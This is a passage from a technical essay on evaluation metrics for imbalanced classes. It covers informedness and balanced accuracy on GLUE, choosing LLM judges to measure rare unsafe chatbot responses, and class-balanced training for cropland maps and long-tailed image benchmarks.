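The published gains are therefore measured over proportional chance. The table shows them recomputed against the majority baseline for eight of the ten columns in Vickers and colleagues' results. It omits STS-B, whose numerical ratings they rounded into classes, and the second version of MNLI.

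| Test | Majority baseline | Published guesser | DistilBERT | Gain over guesser | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 69.1% | 58.1% | 79.7% | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| SST-2 | 50.9% | 51.4% | 90.5% | 39.1 | 39.6 |
| MRPC | 68.4% | 56.7% | 84.2% | 27.5 | 15.8 |
| QQP | 63.2% | 53.5% | 77.4% | 23.9 | 14.2 |
| MNLI (three classes) | 35.5% | 33.5% | 81.4% | 47.9 | 45.9 |
| QNLI | 50.5% | 50.0% | 88.6% | 38.6 | 38.1 |
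| RTE | 52.7% | 49.9% | 57.6% | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| WNLI | 56.3% | 51.8% | 56.3% | 4.5 | 0.0 |

Switching the guessing baseline lowers the average gain from 26.4 points to 21.1. The switch makes little difference on the evenly split tests but halves the gain on CoLA.

The QQP accuracy is probably a misprint. Vickers and colleagues give 77.4 for both accuracy and informedness, which is impossible with these class shares. At 77.4% accuracy, informedness can be at most 64.2, which requires getting all of the smaller class and 64.2% of the larger one right. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) report a QQP score of 88.5 for the same model in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, which would fit an informedness of 77.4. If the accuracy were 88.5, the QQP lift would be about 25 points and the average lift 22.5.

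### An impossible result on WNLI

In WNLI, a model must decide whether a sentence containing a pronoun implies a second sentence in which a noun replaces the pronoun. DistilBERT's accuracy was 56.3% and its informedness was −43.1. Vickers and colleagues consider this their most interesting result. They interpret the accuracy, 4.5 points above the guesser's, as suggesting a weakly predictive model, while the informedness shows that it does much worse than guessing.

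*GLUE* (2018) gives a plausible explanation for such a failure. Some of the second sentences appear in both the training and development sets with opposite answers, so a model that memorises its training examples will get those questions wrong.

But the two numbers contradict each other. The development set has 71 examples, 40 of them in the larger class, and 40/71 is 56.3%. DistilBERT therefore got 40 right, the same as always naming the larger class. If it missed m of the 40, it must have got m of the other 31 right to make up the total. Its informedness is then

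(1 − m/40) + m/31 − 1 = m/31 − m/40

which is never negative. It runs from 0, when m is 0, to 0.225, when m is 31.

An informedness of −43.1 would require an accuracy between about 25% and 32%. For example, a model that got 6 of the 40 and 13 of the 31 right would have that informedness and an accuracy of 26.8%. Perhaps the two figures came from different training runs, or one of them is a mistake. If the informedness is correct, the model fell into the trap, but that would have been just as clear from its accuracy.

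If the accuracy is correct, DistilBERT most likely gave the same answer every time. Sanh and colleagues also report 56.3 for DistilBERT, and the same for an older system based on a model called ELMo. Three simpler trained systems score 0.56 in Prasanna and colleagues' table. If DistilBERT did give the same answer every time, its informedness on WNLI would be 0, and its average over all ten columns would rise from 52.0 to 56.3. In either case, WNLI doesn't show informedness detecting something that accuracy missed.

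The WNLI training examples are evenly split between the two labels, but in 65% of the secret test examples the second sentence does not follow from the first. *BERT* (2018) notes that every trained system submitted until then had scored below the majority baseline of 65.1%, so BERT's developers submitted the majority label for every example. Many other teams did the same, according to *SuperGLUE* (2019), until new methods raised accuracy to 90.4%, compared with an estimated 96% for people.

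A WNLI score below 65.1% was not as bad as it looked, because the training set is evenly split and gives no reason to prefer either answer. Someone guessing from the training shares would expect to score 50%. The difference between the training and test shares can also distort informedness. Vickers and colleagues' software lets users set the odds from the training shares. At those even odds, always giving the more common test answer scores 0.651 × 2 − 0.349 × 2 = 0.60 on the test set, although it uses no information from the sentences. With odds set from the test shares, it scores 0.

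### A model that knows half the answers

Vickers and colleagues also simulated a model of known ability. It gives the right answer with probability a and otherwise guesses, picking each class with probability equal to its share of the data. With a = 0.5 and two equally common classes, it gets half the questions right without guessing and another quarter by lucky guesses. Its accuracy, balanced accuracy and macro F1 are all 75%, while its informedness is 0.5, the fraction of questions it answers without guessing.

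Rescaled balanced accuracy recovers the same number:

(0.75 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 0.5

This works for any number of classes and any class shares. If the model names class k with probability qₖ when it guesses, its recall for class k is a + (1 − a)qₖ. The qₖ add up to 1, so balanced accuracy is a + (1 − a)/K, and rescaling it gives a. The false-alarm rate for class k is (1 − a)qₖ, so every Jₖ equals a, and so does informedness.

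The simulation therefore gives no reason to prefer informedness to rescaled balanced accuracy. Kappa and MCC pass this test as well, but only because the simulated model guesses in proportion to the class shares. In the three-class example, a model that knows half the answers and says "class 1" to everything else gets different results:

| Measure | Guesses by class share | Guesses "class 1" |
|---|---|---|
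| Accuracy | 77% | 85% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Rescaled balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Informedness | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| MCC | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Rescaled balanced accuracy is already used to compare tasks. *NeurIPS'22 Cross-Domain MetaDL competition* (2022) describes a contest in which programs had to learn new classification tasks with varying numbers of classes and examples. In each task, a score of 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant perfection, and the organisers averaged these scores over the tasks. The popular scikit-learn function *balanced_accuracy_score* offers the same kind of adjustment as an option. The scales still differ below zero, since a model that gets everything wrong scores −1 with two classes but only −0.11 with ten.

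Informedness and rescaled balanced accuracy differ when a model is better at some classes than others, as real models are. Vickers and colleagues tested a model called REUNITER on KVQA, a set of questions that require both a picture and background facts. On one type of question, with 5,336 possible answers, accuracy was 66.9%, informedness 64.6 and macro F1 10.8. The model was good at popular answers and poor at obscure ones. Vickers and colleagues call the low F1 unfair, but informedness is high here because it weights each answer by how often the model gives it, so answers the model rarely gives barely affect the score.

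The weighting also explains why informedness (45.9) was higher than accuracy (39.8%) on subtraction questions. Jₖ is never larger than recallₖ, so informedness could not exceed accuracy if the weights were the true class shares. The extra six points must come from the model giving the answers it is good at more often than those answers are the true ones. Vickers and colleagues conclude instead that the model was better at arithmetic than its accuracy indicated. They suggest that with 93 possible answers there is less credit for guessing to remove, but removing credit can't raise a score.

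### Resampling the questions

Another way to deal with uneven classes is to change the test set. *GQA* (2019) introduced a large set of questions about photographs, in which most tomatoes are red and most tables are wooden. It also introduced a balanced version with 1.7 million questions, made by removing questions until the answers within each group of questions were more evenly spread.

Vickers and colleagues ran their half-knowing model on the original and balanced versions, and balancing made little difference to its accuracy or macro F1. On the common yes-or-no types, both metrics stayed near 75%. This is expected because accuracy with balanced classes is a + (1 − a)/K, which is 75% when a = 0.5 and K = 2. Informedness and MCC were close to 0.5 without balancing. On one rare type with 46 questions, they were closer to 0.5 on the original set than on the balanced one, probably because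 balancing removed data.

Vickers and colleagues conclude that balancing is the wrong approach to evaluation. Their argument is good for scoring a finished model, because weighting the classes equally has the same effect as balancing without discarding any data. But a measure applied after training can't stop a model from learning that tables are wooden. Dataset builders still use balancing. *ReasonVQA* (2025) describes keeping the ten most common answers in each group of questions, then repeatedly deleting questions that have the most frequent answers, so that models can't assume the answer without understanding the input.

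GQA also balances answers within groups of similar questions, and a measure computed over all the questions together does not reproduce the effect of that balancing. Suppose a test has 100 questions about the colour of tomatoes, with 90 red and 10 green, and 100 about what tables are made of, with 90 wood and 10 marble. A program given the question but not the picture can answer "red" to every tomato question and "wood" to every table question. Over all 200 questions, its rescaled balanced accuracy is 0.33 and its informedness is 0.91. Both measures are 0 when computed separately for tomatoes and tables.

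## Choosing an AI judge when the behaviour it looks for is rare

Developers who want to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice have no answer key like the one for the GLUE tests, because every new model writes new responses. Many use a second language model, known as a judge, to label each response as a violation or not. They then compare models by the fraction of responses the judge flags.

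Judges make mistakes, so developers first test the candidates on a "golden set" of responses that people have labelled. Violations are usually rare in these sets, and the choice of measure can determine which judge scores highest. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should pick the judge with the highest balanced accuracy.

### How a judge shrinks a difference

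Let x be a model's true violation rate. The judge flags a fraction TPR of the violations (the true-positive rate, or recall) and a fraction FPR of the harmless responses (the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity). The rate it reports is therefore

y = TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x) = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·x

The factor TPR − FPR is J, Peirce's score for tornado forecasts. Suppose that two models have true rates Δx apart and that the judge's error rates are the same for both. FPR then cancels, and the expected difference between the reported rates is

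Δy = J·Δx

A judge with a J of 0.5 halves every difference. For two classes, balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it gives the same ranking of judges as J.

Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% are violations:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 |
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.57 |
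| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| F1 for violations | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Macro F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

B scores higher on accuracy and both versions of F1, while A scores higher on balanced accuracy. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a judge that never flagged anything would score 91.7%, more than either A or B. F1 for violations doesn't count harmless responses that were correctly passed, and its value changes if "harmless" becomes the positive class. If two models' true violation rates are two points apart, the measured difference averages 1.2 points with A and 1.0 with B.

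### Adding sampling noise

With unlimited responses, any judge with a positive J and stable error rates would rank the models correctly, even if it shrank every difference between them by 99%. When the number of responses is limited, the reported rates fluctuate, and these fluctuations can more easily hide or reverse a shrunken difference. J should therefore be compared with the size of the fluctuations.

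If the judge labels n responses from each model, each reported rate has a standard error of √(y(1 − y)/n). For two models with similar rates, the difference has a standard error of about √(2y(1 − y)/n). Dividing the expected difference by this gives

[J / √(y(1 − y))] × Δx × √(n/2)

Only the part in square brackets depends on the judge. It is a signal-to-noise ratio, and doubling it cuts the number of responses needed to a quarter. The counts for A and B give these values:

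| True violation rate | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.69 | 1.76 |
| 8.3% | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| 30% | 1.31 | 1.18 |

At a true violation rate of 8.3%, the judges perform almost equally well, and below about 7% B is better. When violations are rare, nearly all the flags are false alarms, which add noise without helping to separate the models. At a true rate of 2%, A flags 15.7% of responses, and roughly nine in ten of those flags are wrong. To separate models with true rates of 1% and 3% by two standard errors, A would need about 7,000 responses per model, B about 6,500, and a perfect judge about 390.

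Because the golden set contains only 83 violations, each judge's recall has a standard error of about five percentage points. The gap between A and B is small, so even A's lead in J could be partly luck.

Collot and colleagues' other example is less close. Of 1,000 responses, 20% are violations. Judge A catches 50 of the 200 violations and wrongly flags 20 harmless responses, while judge B catches 40 and makes no false alarms. Balanced accuracy is slightly higher for A, at 0.61 to 0.60. But the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.88 for A and 1.02 for B, so detecting the same difference takes about a third more responses with A. B has the higher ratio until violations make up about 62% of responses. Collot and colleagues criticise accuracy for ranking B higher, but B is the better choice here.

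The disagreement can be much larger. Suppose 1% of responses are violations. A judge that catches all of them and flags 30% of harmless responses has a J of 0.70. Another that catches 40% of the violations and flags no harmless responses has a J of 0.40. But the second judge's signal-to-noise ratio is about four times as high, so it needs about a seventeenth as many responses.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) gives the same ranking as the signal-to-noise ratio. *Mind your prevalence!* gives a formula for MCC in terms of sensitivity (recall), specificity and prevalence, which is equivalent to

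MCC = J × √(x(1 − x)) / √(y(1 − y))

At a given true rate, √(x(1 − x)) is the same for every judge, so MCC and the signal-to-noise ratio rank judges in the same order. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) prefer MCC on more general grounds in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. To compare models, though, developers should calculate MCC at the violation rate they expect in those models, which may be far from the rate in the golden set. They can do this from TPR and FPR without new labels.

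The judge with the highest balanced accuracy is therefore the one that shrinks differences between models least. It is often also the one that ranks models best, but when violations are rare, a judge with fewer false alarms can rank them better despite a lower J.

### What the simulation tested

Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated contests, each with three judges and five models. They drew every judge's TPR and FPR independently and evenly between 0 and 1, and every model's violation rate evenly between 1% and 50%. The best judge in a contest was the one that put the most of the ten pairs of models in the right order. They then checked how often each measure, calculated on a simulated golden set, picked that judge:

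| Measure | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The main text gives the sample sizes as 200 responses per model and 800 golden examples, but the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results. The main text also reports that using accuracy or F1 increases ranking error by roughly 30–50%, but in the table, accuracy doubles the loss and F1 almost triples it.

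Half of the simulated judges flag harmless responses at a higher rate than violations, because the simulation draws TPR and FPR from the same range. Much of the comparison therefore tests how well a metric avoids judges that are worse than guessing. J is well suited to this because it is negative for such judges, but developers rarely face that choice. The models' average violation rate is also high, at about 25%, and A beats B at that rate.

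In a further test, Collot and colleagues reduced violations in the golden set to between 0.5% and 5%. Balanced accuracy still had the smallest loss, while the loss from using accuracy more than doubled. This is good evidence that balanced accuracy works well with an uneven golden set. But the procedure they describe changes only the golden set, not the models' violation rates, so it doesn't test the case in which A falls behind B. They also didn't include MCC in the comparison.

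### Undoing the shrinkage

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

x = (y − FPR) / J

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges. If A's raw rate is 15.7%, the corrected rate is (0.157 − 0.145) / 0.614, or about 2%.

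Dividing by J restores the size of a difference but enlarges the noise by the same factor, so it doesn't make the models easier to tell apart. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the corrected rate for n judged responses and m human-labelled ones:

variance = [y(1 − y)/n + (x·TPR(1 − TPR) + (1 − x)·FPR(1 − FPR))/m] / J²

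The y(1 − y)/(nJ²) term is the inverse square of the signal-to-noise ratio, divided by n. The rest comes from uncertainty about the judge's error rates, and judging more responses doesn't reduce it. When the corrected rate is 2%, that uncertainty alone produces a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points for A and 1.8 for B with the 1,000-response golden set above.

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for when a judge helps to show that a model's failure rate is below a set limit. They compare a test that uses only human labels with one that adds a large number of judge labels. When the failure rate is close to a limit of 2%, their condition implies that even a judge with perfect recall helps only if its false-positive rate (FPR) is below about 2%. A and B have FPRs of 14.5% and 7.5%, which are far too high. Comparing two models is less demanding,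 because an error in the estimated FPR cancels if the true FPR is the same for both.

Collot and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on that assumption, and that judges may favour responses from themselves or related models. Even small departures from it can matter. Suppose two models have true rates of 1% and 3%. On average, A will rank them in the wrong order if its false-positive rate is more than 1.2 points higher for the better model than for the worse one. For B the limit is 1.0 point. A's higher J therefore protects it better against a shift of a fixed size, but A is less protected against a shift proportional to the false-positive rate, because 1.2 points is 9% of A's rate and 1.0 point is 13% of B's.

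In May 2026 Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, agreed with Collot and colleagues about the value of J but showed how badly this assumption can fail. Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked the answers as right or wrong. The differences below are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

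| Subject and judge | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen | True difference | Raw judge labels | Corrected with shared error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |

In biology, both judges made the better model look worse, and the correction increased the error. Gemma 4 had the higher J for both models' answers, so choosing a judge by J would not have prevented the reversal. Fiedler had better results with PPI++, which starts from human labels for each model's answers and uses the judge only to make the estimate more precise. Its estimates for biology were in the right direction but, at 13 to 15 points, far too high. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J separately for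 each model, along with the difference.

A judge's error rates can also change over time. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the judges at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. After a vendor upgraded one of the judge models, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not become less accurate.

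### The case against kappa

Collot and colleagues reject Cohen's kappa for two reasons. They argue that kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. Kappa also depends on how common violations are, and can fall towards zero even for a judge that handles the rare class well.

The argument about chance is weak, because J also corrects for chance, giving every blind guesser a score of 0. The truth is also not always known. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that people can reasonably disagree about whether a comment is toxic, and that forcing each rater to choose "yes" or "no" hides this. In their test of five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the judge chosen using the usual measures of agreement performed 34% worse than the one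 chosen using a method that allowed for such disagreement. Balanced accuracy calculated from forced choices has the same problem.

Kappa depends on class shares, as in the three-class example. With the same error rates, A's kappa is 0.61 when half of the responses are violations, 0.38 when 8.3% are and 0.14 when 2% are. But the fall matters to anyone reading the flags, because it reflects a drop in the share of flags that are correct. When 2% of responses are violations, only one flag in ten is correct.

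Other researchers still use kappa, sometimes because of class imbalance. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examines how chatbots respond to users showing signs of psychosis. It chooses kappa over F1 on the grounds that kappa handles uneven classes robustly. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite Collot and colleagues' criticism of raw agreement but use kappa as their main measure for 21 judges.

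Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench, a set of paired responses in which people chose the better one or called a tie. When K labels are balanced, the agreement expected by chance is 1/K. Norman and colleagues believe instead that balanced labels raise it, and they attribute the size of the gap to this. With three equally common labels, the top judge's raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. The published kappa is 0.51, probably because it includes the pairs that people called a tie, while the raw agreement leaves them out.

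For paired responses, Collot and colleagues have no objection to plain accuracy. Either response can come first, so the labels are naturally balanced.

### When people read the flags

A judge can also pick out individual responses for people to check, and then the share of its flags that are correct matters more than J. At MagicSchool, 21 judges each look for one kind of failure, and analysts review what they flag. Rohlfs and colleagues had a second AI judge re-examine 140,000 flags from six months of use, and it confirmed only 6% of them.

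Three changes to a set of AI judges reduced false alarms and raised precision from 0.6% to 48.9% on 2,482 test cases. Each judge ran up to five times and flagged a response only if every run failed it, each used a model chosen to suit it, and the instructions were rewritten to require a clear failure. The total number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43.

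The 21 judges made about 52,000 judgements, so the false-positive rate fell from about 7.6% to 0.1%. If recall stayed the same, balanced accuracy would rise by less than four points, even though the change made the analysts' queue usable. To check that the judges still caught serious problems, Rohlfs and colleagues used language models to generate examples of obvious failures and kept 570 that human reviewers had confirmed. The new system flagged all of them, but recall on subtler, real failures could be lower.

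Cutting false alarms can go too far. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. The paper concludes that a reported rate near zero is weak evidence of the true rate. If the judge caught a random fifth of all failures and made no false alarms, no flags in 1,000 responses would still suggest a true rate below about 1.5%. But that limit doesn't hold if the judge misses whole kinds of failure, because a model prone only to those kinds would appear to have no failures. J and the signal-to-noise ratio don't reveal this problem when they are calculated from pooled counts.

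### More than two labels

Collot and colleagues also recommend balanced accuracy for judges that sort responses into several categories. They warn that it gives every class the same weight, so a rare class with few or unreliable labels can make the score unstable. They suggest different weights when there are many rare classes.

J also no longer describes the shrinkage of every difference. In the three-class example, a classifier that follows the signal reports a share of 0.2 + 0.4xₖ for class k, so it shrinks differences in every class to 40% of their true size. The classifier that finds all of class 2 and calls everything else class 1 has a higher balanced accuracy, 66.7% against 60%. It reports differences in class 2 at full size, but it is useless for comparing models on class 3 because it never detects that class.

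When the classes are equally common, macro J, the plain average of the one-against-rest J values, equals rescaled balanced accuracy, so the two are linearly related. Collot and colleagues also state that they remain linearly related with more than two classes, but this is not true in general, because the one-against-rest values depend on the class shares, as they do in multi-class informedness. Suppose classes 1, 2 and 3 have shares of 70%, 20% and 10%. A classifier that finds all of class 2 and calls the rest class 1 has the same balanced accuracy, 66.7%, as one that finds all of class 3 and calls the rest class 1, but the first has a macro J of 0.56 and the second 0.44.

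## Crop maps and long-tailed image sets under class-balanced training

Balanced accuracy gives every class the same weight when someone scores a finished classifier. Class-balanced training gives every class the same weight while the classifier is learning, so it changes the answers themselves. During training, a program adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a penalty summed over the training examples. A common way to balance the classes is to multiply the penalty for each example by

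weight for class k = n / (K × nₖ)

where n is the number of training examples and nₖ is the number in class k. With 70, 20 and 10 examples, the weights are 0.48, 1.67 and 3.33, so each class has a total weight of 33.3. (The mouse-brain decoder in the next section gets the same treatment.)

Resampling has the same aim. Undersampling discards examples of the common classes, and oversampling repeats examples of the rare ones. In the three-class example, neither method adds new information about class 3. Undersampling to ten examples per class discards 70 of the 100 examples, while oversampling to 70 per class shows the model each class-3 example seven times.

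### Dividing by the class share

Under equal class weights, a correct answer in class k counts 1/(K × pₖ). If the input x leaves class k with probability P(k | x), answering "class k" earns P(k | x) / (K × pₖ) on average. K is the same for every class, so the best answer is the class with the largest ratio

P(k | x) / pₖ

*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) points out that, by Bayes' rule, this is the class under which the input is most likely. The best answer therefore stays the same when the class shares change, provided the distribution of examples within each class does not.

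The division also works after ordinary training. A neural network gives each class a score, or logit, and the probability of a class is proportional to the exponential of its score. Dividing by the class share then means subtracting its logarithm, a technique known as logit adjustment:

adjusted score = score − τ × log pₖ

With τ = 1 this is exactly the division above. In the three-class example it gives the following:

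| Signal | Probabilities of classes 1, 2 and 3 | Divided by class share | Best answer before | Best answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5%, 8.3%, 4.2% | 1.25, 0.42, 0.42 | Class 1 | Class 1 |
| 2 | 50%, 43%, 7% | 0.71, 2.14, 0.71 | Class 1 | Class 2 |
| 3 | 58%, 17%, 25% | 0.83, 0.83, 2.50 | Class 1 | Class 3 |

The classifier now follows the signal instead of always predicting class 1. Its accuracy falls from 70% to 60% and its balanced accuracy rises from 33.3% to 60%, although it has the same information as before.

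Other values of τ make the correction weaker or stronger:

| τ | Answers to signals 1, 2 and 3 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 33.3% |
| 0.25 | 1, 2, 1 | 68% | 46.7% |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 3, 2, 3 | 20% | 46.7% |

With τ = 2, the classifier never predicts the most common class. Someone could accidentally get this result by training with equal class weights and then also dividing by the class shares. Menon and colleagues warn against this kind of double correction.

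### A cropland map of Maine

*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers to tell cultivated land from everything else in Maine. The input was AlphaEarth, a Google product that summarises a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre square in 64 numbers. The labels came from the US Department of Agriculture's crop map. Cultivated land made up 18% of the 20 test patches (about a million pixels), so a map that labelled every pixel as uncultivated would be about 82% accurate.

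They trained on all 8.6 million available pixels, of which 22.5% were cultivated, and also on a balanced sample of 30,000 pixels from each class. The results below are for a random forest. The recalls in the second row were calculated from its published accuracy and balanced accuracy.

| Training data | Accuracy | Recall, cultivated | Recall, other land | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
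| All 8.6 million pixels | 93.75% | 86.2% | 95.4% | 90.8% |
| Balanced sample of 60,000 | 92.45% | 92.8% | 92.4% | 92.6% |

Across all the classifiers, balanced accuracy was 89.6% to 90.8% with the full data and 92.4% to 93.0% with the balanced sample. Mughees and colleagues say that balancing lowered accuracy by about one point. For the two classifiers they trained on both the full data and the balanced sample, the drops were 1.3 and 1.4 points.

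The balanced random forest correctly identified about 12,000 more cultivated pixels than the forest trained on all the data, but it also wrongly marked about 25,000 more pixels as cultivated. Its map is better only if missing a cultivated pixel is more than twice as bad as wrongly marking one. It is clearly worse for measuring farmland, since it overstates the cultivated area of the test patches by about 27%, compared with 7% for the other forest.

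Mughees and colleagues suggest that the small balanced sample is arguably the better default for a cropland map. But their comparison changes both the class balance and the amount of data. The balanced sample is about 140 times smaller than the full set and has 30,000 cultivated pixels instead of about 1.9 million. The loss of data probably did little harm, since neighbouring pixels are much alike, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. They could have separated them by training a model on all the pixels and dividing its predicted probabilities by the class shares. This needs no retraining and is equivalent to marking a pixel as cultivated when its predicted probability exceeds 22.5% instead of 50%.

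The test patches aren't typical of Maine, either. Only about 3% of the state is cultivated, and Mughees and colleagues kept only patches that were at least 10% cultivated. If the recalls stayed the same across the whole state, the random forest trained on all the data would be 95.1% accurate and the balanced one 92.4%, while a map with no farmland would be 97% accurate. The two models would probably do better than these estimates, because their errors cluster along field edges and most of Maine is forest. Still, a mapmaker who wants the fewest errors statewide should adjust the probabilities towards a 3% cultivated share, which is the opposite of balancing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) gives the general rule of adding the logarithm of the class's share where the model will be used and subtracting the logarithm of its share in training. Balancing is the special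 case in which every class has the same target share.

### Why long-tailed image tests are balanced

Image recognition has a similar problem, with hundreds or thousands of classes. A dataset is long-tailed if a few classes have many examples and many others have very few. ImageNet-LT, a standard example, has 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 training images each.

No single class dominates such a dataset. The largest class in ImageNet-LT has 1.1% of the training images, so a model that always predicted it would score poorly on any measure. The risk is that a model will recognise a few hundred common classes and neglect the rest.

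Researchers usually deal with this by testing on the same number of images from every class, 50 each for ImageNet-LT. Accuracy then equals balanced accuracy, and all three versions of chance are 0.1%. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) gives the skew of the training data as the reason for using a balanced test set. A practical reason is that a test set of 50,000 images with the same class shares as the training data would have only about two images from each of the rarest classes, too few to measure recall. Balanced test sets are also easy to get, because researchers often make a long-tailed dataset by removing training images from a balanced one and leaving its test set alone.

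When the classes are equalised, the published accuracy doesn't measure how often the model would be right on images with the same class proportions as the training set.

### Common and rare classes in recent work

Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, compared many methods on ImageNet-LT. Common classes have more than 100 training images and rare ones fewer than 20. Each figure is the average recall in the group:

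| Method | Common | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 38.1% | 8.8% | 44.9% |
| Ordinary training, then logit adjustment | 61.4% | 47.6% | 28.2% | 50.3% |
| Final layer retrained on class-balanced samples | 61.9% | 45.9% | 27.0% | 49.5% |
| Logit adjustment during training | 62.1% | 48.4% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| The same with a stronger adjustment | 61.1% | 49.2% | 32.9% | 51.6% |
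| Stronger adjustment plus contrastive learning | 65.3% | 55.4% | 41.3% | 57.3% |

Subtracting the logarithms of the class priors after ordinary training more than triples the recall of rare classes and lowers that of common ones by 4.6 points. So, as with the always-"class 1" rule in the three-class example, the network had learned much more about the rare classes than its answers showed. Building the adjustment into the loss adds less than a point. Contrastive learning, which trains the network to represent images of the same class similarly, gives the largest further gain and brings recall of the common classes almost back to its original level.

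Zhu and colleagues' own contribution concerns the strength of the adjustment, τ. In theory, τ = 1 is best with unlimited data, but they got higher average recall with larger values on most datasets. Of the values they list, 1.3 gave the highest average recall on a set of photographs of places. The evidence on ImageNet-LT is weak because the gain is half a point and results varied by 0.7 to 0.8 points between runs. They also appear to have chosen τ by its recall on the test images, which favours their method.

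They also built a dataset with an uneven test set by cutting objects out of photographs in the LVIS collection. Their method raised the average recall across its 1,203 classes from 18.9% to 25.0%, but lowered recall for common classes from 45.5% to 40.9%. Recall for rare classes rose only from 0.3% to 3.3%. Some classes have a single training image, and giving that image more weight adds no information about how other images of the class would look.

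Models already trained on huge image collections do much better. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on the photographs of places, recall for rare classes was 3.5% with ordinary training from scratch and 24.2% with their method. *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) reports 53.8% after further training of a general-purpose model. On CIFAR-100-LT, a long-tailed set of small photographs in 100 classes, *LT-Soups* (2025) reports 88.2% for common classes and 78.0% for rare ones. According to *SciLT* (2026), starting from a general-purpose model helps rare classes more than common ones on ImageNet-LT and the photographs of places, but helps little on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal species. One likely reason for the large gains is that classes with few images in these benchmarks are often familiar things that the general-purpose model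 has seen many times, so they are rare only in the last stage of training.

### Choosing 200 images to label

In *Fair Subset Selection Across Overlapping Categories* (August 2026), Xu, Zhang and Nguyen studied which images to choose when the training set must be small. They selected 200 or 400 images from a long-tailed pool, trained a simple classifier on features from CLIP, an existing image model, and tested it on a balanced set. Uniform selection draws images at random. Class-balanced selection repeatedly adds a random image from the class with the fewest images selected so far.

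| Pool and number of images | Uniform, all classes | Balanced, all classes | Uniform, rarest 30% | Balanced, rarest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, 200 | 69.6% | 90.6% | 31.9% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, 200 | 27.0% | 43.7% | 2.1% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, 400 | 33.7% | 54.2% | 2.2% | 55.8% |

Both training sets were the same size here, so the comparison is cleaner than the one in Maine. Uniform selection of 200 images left about 39 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100-LT with no images, and a classifier can't learn a class without examples of it. Balanced selection included two images of every class. Unlike reweighting, it added new information about the rare classes, but it included fewer images of the common ones.

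Xu and colleagues' own method also spreads its selection across the classes, but favours images that differ from one another. It was 0.7 to 1.6 points less accurate than balanced selection in 11 of 12 tests on the two CIFAR pools, though usually more accurate on the rarest classes. They conclude that it trades accuracy on frequent classes for accuracy on the rarest.

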